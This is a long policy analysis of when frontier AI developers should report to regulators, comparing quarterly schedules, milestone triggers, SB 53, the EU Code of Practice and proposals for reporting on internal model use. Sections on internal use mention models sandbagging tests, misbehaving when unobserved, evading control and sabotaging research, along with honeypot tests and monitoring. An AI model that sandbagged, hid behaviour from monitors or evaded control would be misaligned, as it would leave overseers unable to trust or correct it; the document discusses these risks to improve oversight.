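Comments on the proposal were due by October 11, 2024. The safety organisations mostly accepted quarterly reports but wanted faster notice of surprises, while the trade associations wanted fewer reports.

The Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended keeping and expanding the quarterly reports. Companies would describe all their safety and security measures in the first report and any changes in each later one. They would also report unforeseen behaviours within one week of discovery. Chaudhry defined these as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the activities in the last notice. He argued that capabilities improve unevenly and unpredictably, so a development that matters to national defence could happen within days, between two reports. He also proposed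 a confidential channel for employees, who may notice a problem before their company is ready to report it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, also thought the quarterly schedule was generally appropriate. MIRI (2024) proposed that a company that unexpectedly decides on a run above the threshold should tell the department promptly, for example within one business week. In the worst case above, a one-week deadline would cut the wait from 90 days to about 7. MIRI added that this duty may remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report.

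A third comment, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, similarly suggested that the department ask for extra reports outside the schedule, because quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs.

MIRI also suggested making the interval proportional to the typical length of a large training run. If most large runs last three months, a developer that reports quarterly is unlikely to start and finish one between reports. If runs shorten to one month, the same developer could complete two or three. MIRI wanted the department to track how long runs last and how accurately companies predict their own plans, and to adjust the interval accordingly. It recognised that the length of runs might become a poor guide once AI systems do more of the research, or once more of the gains come from extra computing power when a model is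 in use. Changing the interval repeatedly would also make it harder for companies to plan, which would weaken one of the department's reasons for fixed dates.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports only. It argued that each report would need work from many teams, including those responsible for computing infrastructure, model development, red-teaming and forecasting customers' demand for computing power, and from their lawyers.

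The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. CCIA (2024) argued that the department hadn't justified a quarterly schedule and that the department's staff would struggle to review so much material quickly. The Software & Information Industry Association also asked for reports once or twice a year. SIIA (2024) raised particular concerns about start-ups, and warned that too much data could make the information less valuable to the department. All three associations thought the official estimate of 5,000 hours a year across all companies was too low.

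Fewer reports would make the worst-case delay much longer. If notices were due only on January 15 and July 15, a run decided on January 16 would first appear in a notice 180 days later. If the developer then took the full 60 days allowed to answer questions, the department might not have the details until 240 days, or about eight months, after the decision.

If notices were annual, the six-month look-ahead would also cover only half the year. A notice on January 15 would cover plans up to July 15, so a company that had already planned a run for September would not have to report it until the following January. None of the three associations proposed a longer look-ahead. A 12-month look-ahead would close this gap, although plans made that far ahead are less reliable.

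The associations had a stronger objection to repeated reporting. All three asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a model or cluster that it had already reported. In the proposal's introduction, the department promised a "simple notification" for companies with no changes since their last report, but the regulation itself only provided a way for companies to affirm that they had no qualifying activities. CCIA suggested letting a company affirm that an activity was continuing without describing it again. This would save work for both the company and the department, and the department would still hear from the company every quarter. The rule would need to specify which changes require a full report, because otherwise a company could describe a much larger run as a continuation of the same activity.

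### Duties on the company and not the model

Another argument for fixed intervals starts from who should be regulated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) argues that the law should cover large AI developers as companies. The paper's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

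One of their reasons is that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. They also argue that disagreements over how to count compute allow developers to keep a model just under a threshold.

They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, vet new staff poorly, or quietly abolish an internal committee that was meant to prevent such failures. It might also combine two models that are each fairly safe alone, such as a capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

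Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which offer their services continuously and whose internal failures can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with medicines, which a manufacturer usually can't make more dangerous after shipping. AI developers resemble banks because they keep running and changing their systems after release.

The paper is about which companies the law should cover and takes no position on what duties they should have, but its reasoning can support periodic reports. A developer can let its security decline for months without starting a training run or releasing a model. A rule based only on those milestones would never require it to describe the decline, but a quarterly reporting rule would. Chaudhry's proposal for regular updates on safety and security measures would collect much of this information.

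Coverage and deadlines are separate choices, which weakens this argument. A law can cover a company because of its spending and still require a report whenever that company trains or releases a model. SB 53 already does something similar by requiring both periodic and milestone-triggered reports from large developers.

The comparison with banks also shows the limits of fixed dates. If a failure inside a company can make its products dangerous overnight, a quarterly report might arrive three months too late. Periodic reports are better suited to conditions that change slowly, such as staffing, security practices and the division of responsibility for safety. A new model's capabilities can change much faster, and a company-wide summary might describe them in one paragraph.

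A spending trigger can also miss a company that produces a capable model cheaply, for example by distilling someone else's. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that model-based rules have a role, but they want lawmakers to give them less weight.

### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

Two states have enacted company-level duties of this kind. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to register, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits.

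Registration helps the government identify which companies should be reporting, a problem the Commerce proposal left open. SB 53 has no equivalent duty. With a register, officials can notice when a listed company misses a deadline, though they still have to find companies that should have registered and didn't. A register also goes out of date unless companies have to renew their entries or report changes.

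An annual audit is slower than a quarterly report, but an auditor checks the company's account, which none of the notices in the Commerce proposal provided for. If an audit covers a calendar year and the auditor finishes three months after the year ends, a failure in January will appear in the audit about 14 months later. That delay may be acceptable for finding out whether a company has followed its own safety procedures over the year, since the auditor needs a period of records to examine, but it is far too long for learning that a training run has started.

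## How do reports tied to development milestones work?

A milestone-triggered report can reach the regulator within days of an event, and sometimes before it. Existing rules and proposals tie reports to five events: a planned training run, a large rise in computing power, the discovery of a dangerous capability, a release, and a substantial modification of a released model. In most cases the developer decides whether the event has happened, which causes many of the problems with milestones.

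### A planned training run

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes that developers notify a regulator before training a system with more than 10^26 FLOP. This threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a small number of systems. In 2024, he expected only a few companies to train at this scale, and only once or twice a year, so a regulator would receive few notices.

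At this stage the regulator can still influence the whole project. It can ask how the company will protect the weights and when it will test the model, and the company can easily change its plans. The risk assessment that Belfield would add later could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plants need. In it, the company would describe the capabilities it expects, its information security and its testing plans, and independent assessors could comment.

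However, a safety case written before training has to rely on forecasts, and new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, so it recommends using compute to trigger notices and closer scrutiny, but not using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. This makes a compulsory notice easier to justify than the prior approval that Belfield suggests might follow.

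A regulator also has a better chance of noticing a missing report at this milestone than at later ones, because a large run occupies a lot of hardware for weeks. Belfield proposes giving auditors anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't respond in time might be working on an undeclared run. The government would halt any undeclared run and could penalise both the developer and the data centre.

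The EU's Article 52 notice can also come before training, and it starts another deadline for companies that have signed the Code of Practice. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they must finalise their safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access to it within five business days. The AI Office can read the framework within about five weeks of the notice, possibly while the model is still training. Companies must also estimate in the framework when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, which gives the AI Office some warning of later milestones.

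### A rise in effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model uses three times as much compute as the previous one, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, its effective compute is nine times as high.

Three developers have used increases in effective compute to decide when to test their models. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the multiples as 2× for OpenAI, 4× for Anthropic and 6× for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The companies did not have to send the results to a government, but a law could require a report at each multiple.

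Suppose a law did this, and a developer has just reported on a model at 10^26 FLOP. It keeps training the model to 10^27 FLOP with the same algorithms on the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example. The extra training takes about 260 days.

| Multiple | Reports due at | Number of reports | Days after the 10^26 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 29, 87 and 203 |
| 4× | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 87 |
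| 6× | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | 145 |

Under the 2× rule, the gaps between reports double each time, from 29 days to 58 and then 116. This makes sense if capability rises with each doubling of compute rather than with each extra day of training. But the regulator gets reports less often as the model becomes more capable. Under the 4× rule, the finished model has been trained with 2.5 times as much compute as the version in the last report, and the next report isn't due until training compute reaches 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

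Adjusting for better algorithms can greatly change how many checkpoints a model passes. Suppose the developer instead trains a new model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Its effective compute is nine times that of the old model, so it passes all three of the 2× checkpoints and the single checkpoint under each of the other rules. If only raw compute counted, it would pass one 2× checkpoint and none of the others.

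But effective compute is harder for an outsider to check. A cloud company's records show roughly how much raw compute a customer used, while the estimate of the efficiency gain comes from the developer's own experiments. If raw compute hasn't changed, a developer could honestly estimate the same gain at 1.9× or 2.1×, and only the higher estimate would require a report under a 2× rule.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how much a model's abilities can change within one multiple. Anthropic's early policy called for a 6× buffer between the models it tested and dangerous capabilities. With tests at every 4×, a model that passed one test should still have been below the threshold at the next. But on the web page that records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its techniques couldn't confidently predict the buffer, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Any choice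 between 2×, 4× and 6× is therefore partly guesswork.

Anthropic also had a time limit, because post-training can improve a model without adding much compute. At first it had to test again after three months. It once finished testing three days late, and said that the extra time had improved the evaluations. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval had made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the trigger to a 4× rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

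Readers of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the new version set a firm deadline. One objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or compute had risen by more than 4×. Someone replied that the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. If "routinely" meant every two months, a full assessment could start almost eight months after the last one without breaking the rule.

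All three companies have since replaced the versions that set these multiples. Under its policy of July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of changes in compute. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists OpenAI's Version 2, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, as the versions in force that November. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now produces Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and Safeguards Reports, which cover the protections around it.

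### A dangerous capability found in testing

A rule can also require a report when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a capability is closer to what regulators care about than compute is. If the developer finds it before release, the regulator can still ask for tighter security, more tests or a delay. But the model's weights already exist by the time it is tested, so it may be too late to prevent a theft.

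Developers' own policies work in a similar way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it covered in 2024 used capability thresholds, with stronger security and safeguards for models that approached them. For a hypothetical government-run AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders whenever a model shows a capability on a list fixed in advance. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for pausing development, so that leaders would have time to decide what to do.

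She finds existing thresholds too vague for this. When she wrote in September 2025, Anthropic hadn't specified which capabilities would put a model in its next safety level, even though it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI was the only company to name the benchmarks it would use, but it hadn't said which scores would trigger most of its responses.

Anthropic has since had trouble defining one of these thresholds, which covers models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A reporting deadline tied to this threshold would have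 changed with each revision.

Comparing a new model with an older one may be easier than deciding whether the new one has crossed an absolute threshold. Anthropic promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Deciding whether a model is clearly more capable also takes judgement, but a developer can do this by running the same tests on both models.

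A capability trigger works only if somebody runs the tests, and a duty to report the results gives developers a reason not to run them, as Kolt and colleagues pointed out. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to describe and justify their trigger points for light evaluations in the framework they give to the AI Office. They can base these points on time, compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses per answer, or which tools it can use. If a light evaluation finds something worrying, the company may need to do a deeper or full assessment.

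These trigger points require a test but not a report. The AI Office can see from the framework when the company plans to test its model, and could object if the points were too far apart, but it normally has to wait for the Model Report to see the results.

### A release

Release is the most common milestone in current law, probably because it is the easiest to observe. The EU and California both require a report at release, but the reports are very different.

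The EU's version is the Model Report, which is described in a voluntary Code. Regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the AI Act, explains CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance in another way and, as Kodama and Chen note, may receive more requests for information.

California's milestone-triggered report is the transparency report required by SB 53 (California, 2025). Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in the system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model.

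| | EU Model Report | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Due | By the time the model goes on the market | Before or at deployment |
| Reader | AI Office | The public |
| Permitted delay | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report | None |
| Evidence on risk | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Summaries, from large developers only |
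| After release | Updates when the case for safety weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models | A new report for a substantially modified version |

The Model Report gives a regulator much more useful information. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so the AI Office can watch for those conditions after release. The company also describes how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months and how future versions might differ.

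Neither report gives the government time to object before release. A developer can send the Model Report on the day it puts the model on the market. If the developer uses the permitted delay, the AI Office will have only the interim report for the first three weeks. California sees the transparency report when the public does. Both governments can ask questions and penalise violations afterwards, but by then people are using the model.

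Instead, the Code relies on companies to stop themselves. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. An early report to the AI Office would fit naturally in that period, when the company would have a nearly finished model and probably a planned release date, but the Code doesn't call for one.

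Belfield suggests that developers could eventually need a regulator's approval, based on independent tests, to release high-risk models. The regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before agreeing. Developers would then have to submit the report early enough for the regulator to review it, and a slow review would delay the release. Under the current rules, a developer can release the model even if a short-staffed regulator takes months to read the report.

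### A substantial modification

SB 53 requires another transparency report before or when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, because updates after release can make the original report out of date. The section that creates this duty doesn't define the phrase, but a large developer's published framework must describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

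A large developer therefore helps set its own deadline. If its framework says only a new generation of model counts as a substantial modification, a year of smaller improvements might not require a report. The company can also change its definition, but it must publish and explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must also report substantial modifications, but it doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know how it defines them.

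The Code of Practice is more specific. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code gives examples:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, such as from further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
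- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original evaluations were wrong or out of date

The deadline depends on whether the company caused the change. If it deliberately changes a model on the market, for example by letting it browse the web, it must finish any necessary update to the report before releasing the change. If outside researchers find a way around the model's safeguards, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. In both cases, the company gives the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of confirming it, although the possible delay of 15 business days also applies to updates.

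"A reasonable amount of time" could mean a week or three months. The AI Office most needs to know quickly when a company discovers a new weakness, because the weakness already affects a model that people are using, whereas a deliberate change can wait until the company finishes its assessment. A short notice within a few days, followed by the full update, would work better for newly discovered weaknesses.

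For the most capable models, the six-month deadline limits how old a report can get. Besides the exemption for models that haven't changed, a signatory can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. Suppose a signatory skips an update due on July 10 because it plans to release a more capable model on August 1. If the release slips to October, the AI Office could be left with a nine-month-old report. The Code doesn't say when the skipped update becomes due.

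### How developers can avoid a milestone

A developer can sometimes change when it reaches a milestone by calling an event something else. A rule tied to general availability might never have required a report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. SB 53's broader definition of deployment is much harder to avoid, but a developer can still postpone deployment while its own staff use the model every day.

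A developer can also split one large change into several small ones. Suppose it updates a model every month, and each update raises the model's score on a test by 15%. After five updates the score has doubled, but the company could honestly say that no single update was substantial. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to avoid reporting, because many companies release software in small steps anyway.

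Continuous training makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has used 10^27 FLOP and receives another 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning every week, enough to occupy the example cluster for just under three days. Without better algorithms, the model would take 100 weeks to reach the next 2× checkpoint, and it might improve enormously in that time.

As with any missing milestone report, the regulator couldn't tell during those 100 weeks whether the developer had nothing to report or had ignored the rule. Users might notice that the model had improved, but they wouldn't know whether the improvement came from training, new tools or more computing power per answer.

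### Making milestones harder to avoid

The simplest way to prevent splitting is to measure each change from the last report rather than the last update. In the example of monthly updates, a rule requiring a report after a 50% rise in the score would then apply at the third update, when the total rise reached 52%. Anthropic's old time limit followed this principle by counting accumulated post-training improvements.

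A legislator could also define the events in advance instead of leaving this to developers. The Code's examples are a good start because a company can check several of them, such as whether a model has new tools. Hastings-Woodhouse wants rules to name the capabilities that require a report and the evaluations for detecting them, with cautious thresholds while the science is immature.

However, fixed definitions become outdated. When Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024, it argued that they could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A regulator that named tests in a rule would need to revise the list regularly, perhaps every year. It could keep the list in guidance to avoid needing new legislation each time.

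Adding a periodic deadline to a milestone rule, in the form of a maximum gap between reports, would deal with continuous training. With a six-month limit, the regulator in the example would receive at least three reports during the 100 weeks, even if the model never reached a checkpoint. Exemptions from the deadline need care because a company that wrongly decides its model hasn't changed won't report. The Code's measure on updates doesn't require a signatory to tell the AI Office when it uses an exemption. A nil report naming the exemption would remove most of the doubt about why a company hadn't submitted a full report.

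To check whether a developer reported the milestones it reached, auditors would need a log of every change to a model, including the date, the compute used, any tests, and the company's decision on whether the change required a report. Anthropic's policy provides for roughly annual third-party reviews of whether the company has followed its main procedures. Such a reviewer could easily find an evaluation that was three days late, but would find it much harder to judge whether a 15% improvement was "substantial" if the company had defined the term vaguely.

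The penalty also affects how carefully developers keep such logs. Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't publish a required report or follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, at $500 million. If reporting a modification would delay an important release by several weeks, the company might prefer to risk the fine.

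## How are models reported on during training and internal use?

Developers use their models before release, so a report due at release describes work that is already finished. Some of this use happens while the model is still in training. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to debug the training run for new versions. Anthropic has said its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview in the later stages of the model's development.

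Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Staff had access to the model for six weeks before Anthropic announced it, and a rule based on release would not have required a report in that time.

The gap between internal use and release varies between models. OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR three weeks of access to GPT-5 before its launch, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Some internal models have no release date. Developers make "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public version's safety filters. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much Mythos Preview helps people with virology. A release report normally describes the safer version that customers get.

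Under the EU's Code of Practice, the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model internally, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the AI Office normally gets that report when the model goes on the market, so it learns about the internal use afterwards. Delaney and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether the AI Act covers models that a company only uses internally.

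### The wording of California's three-month rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use for the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text.

The words "any assessment" don't specify how often a developer must assess the risk. That depends on the developer's own published framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and which it must follow. A developer that commits in its framework to an assessment before each new model goes into extensive internal use will have something to summarise each time that happens. One that commits to a single assessment a year might have nothing to summarise in three quarters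 out of four, and could still be complying with the law.

The Act specifies the contents of transparency reports but not of summaries. A summary could be ten pages long or a single paragraph concluding that the risk is low. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they can easily avoid doing so by keeping the summary short and vague.

The definitions narrow the duty further. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company whose models did half of its research would not have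 to mention this unless its assessment treated it as part of such a risk.

The Act doesn't define "internal use", and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples takes 29 days to reach that threshold. If staff started using a snapshot of the model on day 20, the developer could argue that the snapshot wasn't yet a frontier model.

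The biggest weakness is that the developer chooses the schedule. The Act doesn't define "reasonable" or require the Office to approve the schedule. If a developer chose to report at the end of June and December, a model that its staff started using on February 24 might first appear in a summary 126 days later. For Mythos Preview, that summary would have come 84 days after the public announcement. The Attorney General could argue in court that such a schedule was unreasonable.

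The same freedom lets a developer report sooner. The sentence doesn't seem to require calendar dates, so a company could promise a summary within two weeks of putting a new model into extensive use, and another every quarter. Lawmakers could make that the default with a short amendment.

### What is known of the first year

The Act took effect on January 1, 2026, before the state was fully ready to receive reports. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early legal guide, said the Office hadn't released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, the Office now has an online portal that accepts the periodic summaries. The page doesn't give the number received.

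As of December 2026, no summary appears to be public, nor does any developer's reporting schedule or a count of the summaries sent. A developer that sent one every three months, counting from January 1, would have sent three by early October, with a fourth due around the new year, but outsiders can't tell whether any company did this.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of their internal models. Legislators amended it to require confidential summaries instead, to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. The final Act also exempts the summaries from the state's public records law.

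The Act doesn't explicitly require the Office to review or report on these internal-use summaries. By contrast, the Office must review developers' incident reports and, from January 1, 2027, produce an anonymised annual report on them. The provision that lets the Office pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government doesn't mention the summaries. An official who read about an alarming model in a summary might therefore be unsure whether she could share the summary outside the Office.

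The state could publish the number of summaries and their dates each year without revealing trade secrets. That would at least show whether companies are filing.

### What should start the clock?

Three proposals would give regulators more information than SB 53 does. All three combine reports at fixed intervals with reports triggered by changes in between, but the triggers differ.

Delaney and colleagues' guide, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer first asks whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. It might, if it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or was trained in a way that makes it harder to rule out misalignment, meaning goals that its developers didn't intend. If the risk is higher, the developer checks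 whether its previous safety case still holds, and if it doesn't, an update is due within 14 days. The developer also reports every three months regardless, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in a developer's use of internal models, or after 90 days, whichever is sooner. They admit that "significant change" needs a firmer definition and suggest Delaney and colleagues' test as one possibility. They would also have developers report new uses of models for privileged tasks, such as maintaining training infrastructure, even when the existing safety case covers them. For example, a company might let a model it has already released approve changes to its training code. The model would be no more capable than the public version, so it might not count as riskier under Delaney and colleagues' first question.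 But the regulator should know about the new use because the model could now do much more damage.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), focuses on the automation of AI research. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model at 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would report every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research AI systems do. The extra report is therefore tied to a change in how the company works, which may happen some time after a new model arrives.

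Anthropic's July 2026 policy, described earlier, also combines a reporting interval with a trigger, though the company sets its own rules and can change them.

| Design | Trigger | Time allowed after the trigger | Longest gap between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None, unless the developer's schedule includes one | n/a | Three months, or as the developer specifies |
| Delaney and colleagues | A riskier internal system that the last safety case doesn't cover | 14 days | Three months |
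| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change in internal use | Not specified | 90 days |
| ARI | A material change in research automation | Four business days from discovery | One quarter |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | 30 days | Six months |

These rules would have set different deadlines for Mythos Preview. If the 14 days had started with the first internal use, Delaney and colleagues' report would have been due on March 10, four weeks before the announcement. Under Anthropic's current policy, adopted later, the analysis would have been due on March 26 if the company had recognised the greater risk on the first day, or after the announcement if it had taken three weeks to decide.

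The filing date under ARI's blueprint is harder to work out. Anthropic reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, which would probably count as a material change. But a company only discovers such a gain after its staff have used the model for a while. If Anthropic had discovered it on Friday, March 20, the filing would have been due the following Thursday. That filing would have covered research automation, but might have omitted the cyber abilities that made the model dangerous. ARI's blueprint addresses those abilities through each developer's safety framework, which must specify when the company notifies federal authorities.

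All of these deadlines can fall after staff have started using the model, though the developer may have some test results before then. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to test Mythos Preview before wide internal use, including checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A company could send the regulator a short notice with such results on the first day of use, then take two weeks to write the full safety case.

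Frequent model changes complicate any reporting trigger. Internal models go through many short-lived variants, and under Delaney and colleagues' test, an increase in even one risk factor calls for an update. A team that improves its model every week could therefore have to report every week. Charnock and colleagues worry that frequent reporting would encourage companies to rush reports or complete them improperly. Delaney and colleagues reduce the work by ignoring minor changes, such as a single new tool, and by letting developers reuse recent test results that are still valid.

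### Has Anthropic kept to its own interval?

Delaney and colleagues cite a Risk Report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 and an update on the alignment risks of Mythos Preview that it had published by late April. Risk Reports can be at most six months apart, so the next full one was due by August. Both documents predate that deadline, so they can't show whether Anthropic has kept to the interval.

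One advantage of publishing reports is that outsiders can notice if Anthropic misses a Risk Report, whereas only the Office of Emergency Services can see a missed SB 53 summary.

### What should a report contain?

Delaney and colleagues want developers to make a safety case against two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the report covers means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, evidence about means includes the share of real programming tasks in the company's codebase that the model can complete. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Evidence about opportunity includes the model's permissions and the systems that monitor it.

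They expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken first, since models keep getting more capable. A developer that wrote in January that its model was too weak to sabotage research shouldn't repeat the claim in April without testing the model again.

Their standard for safety is that internal use shouldn't create meaningfully more risk than publicly available AI systems already do. This is practical because a developer can run the same tests on its internal model and a public one. But public models also become more dangerous over time. A developer could truthfully report little additional risk every time while the total risk grew, so regulators would also need figures they can compare from year to year. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern, that developers may justify their own governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker.

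Charnock and colleagues set out 15 questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and how much of the computing power for running models internally goes to them
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work on the training pipeline a human expert reviews
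- **Mitigations:** what safeguards the company uses, how it has tested them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, what bad behaviour it watches for, and how it reviews its rules

They suggest that companies that find this too much start with four questions, one from each category. The questions cover differences in capability, human review of changes to the training pipeline, safeguards, and the company's plans for responding to bad behaviour.

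One of their measurements, the share of computing power used by internal models, would need adjusting for a quarterly report because they suggest averaging it over only the month before publication. Suppose internal models used 60% of computing power in January and February but only 20% in March. The report would give 20%, although the quarterly average would be 47% if total use was the same each month. An average over the whole reporting period would be harder to manipulate.

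ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the models had done, but only as a supplement. This seems sensible, since Delaney and colleagues note that the results of staff surveys about productivity depend on how the company words the questions and whom it asks.

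ARI also wants companies to report what share of autonomous work a human examines, and whether the reviewers have enough time and information to assess it properly. The second part is important because the share can stay the same while the workload grows. If a model produces 10,000 outputs one quarter and 100,000 the next, and people review 10% both times, the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each output in the second quarter.

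ARI sets out separate filings for research automation because automation could speed up progress in every other area of risk, and because people oversee less of the work as automation advances. The filings would also provide evidence on whether AI systems that improve AI lead to runaway progress or soon stall.

California may move in this direction. In November 2026, a panel of experts that Governor Newsom convened recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The panel also recommended independent testing throughout training and a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could hardly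 enforce such a cap without regular figures on automation. The proposals aren't binding and need the legislature's approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

### Which facts change slowly?

The best deadline for a piece of information depends on how quickly it can change and how soon the regulator would need to respond.

| Information | How it usually changes | Suitable deadline |
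|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for autonomous research | Gradually | Quarterly, as an average |
| Number of staff with access, and security vetting | Gradually | Quarterly |
| Rules on internal use and how the company reviews them | Occasionally | Quarterly, listing changes |
| A much more capable model enters internal use | At once | Trigger |
| Staff get a version without safety filters | At once | Trigger |
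| A model gets permission to change important systems without approval | At once | Trigger |
| Training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor | At once, though the company may discover it later | Trigger, running from discovery |
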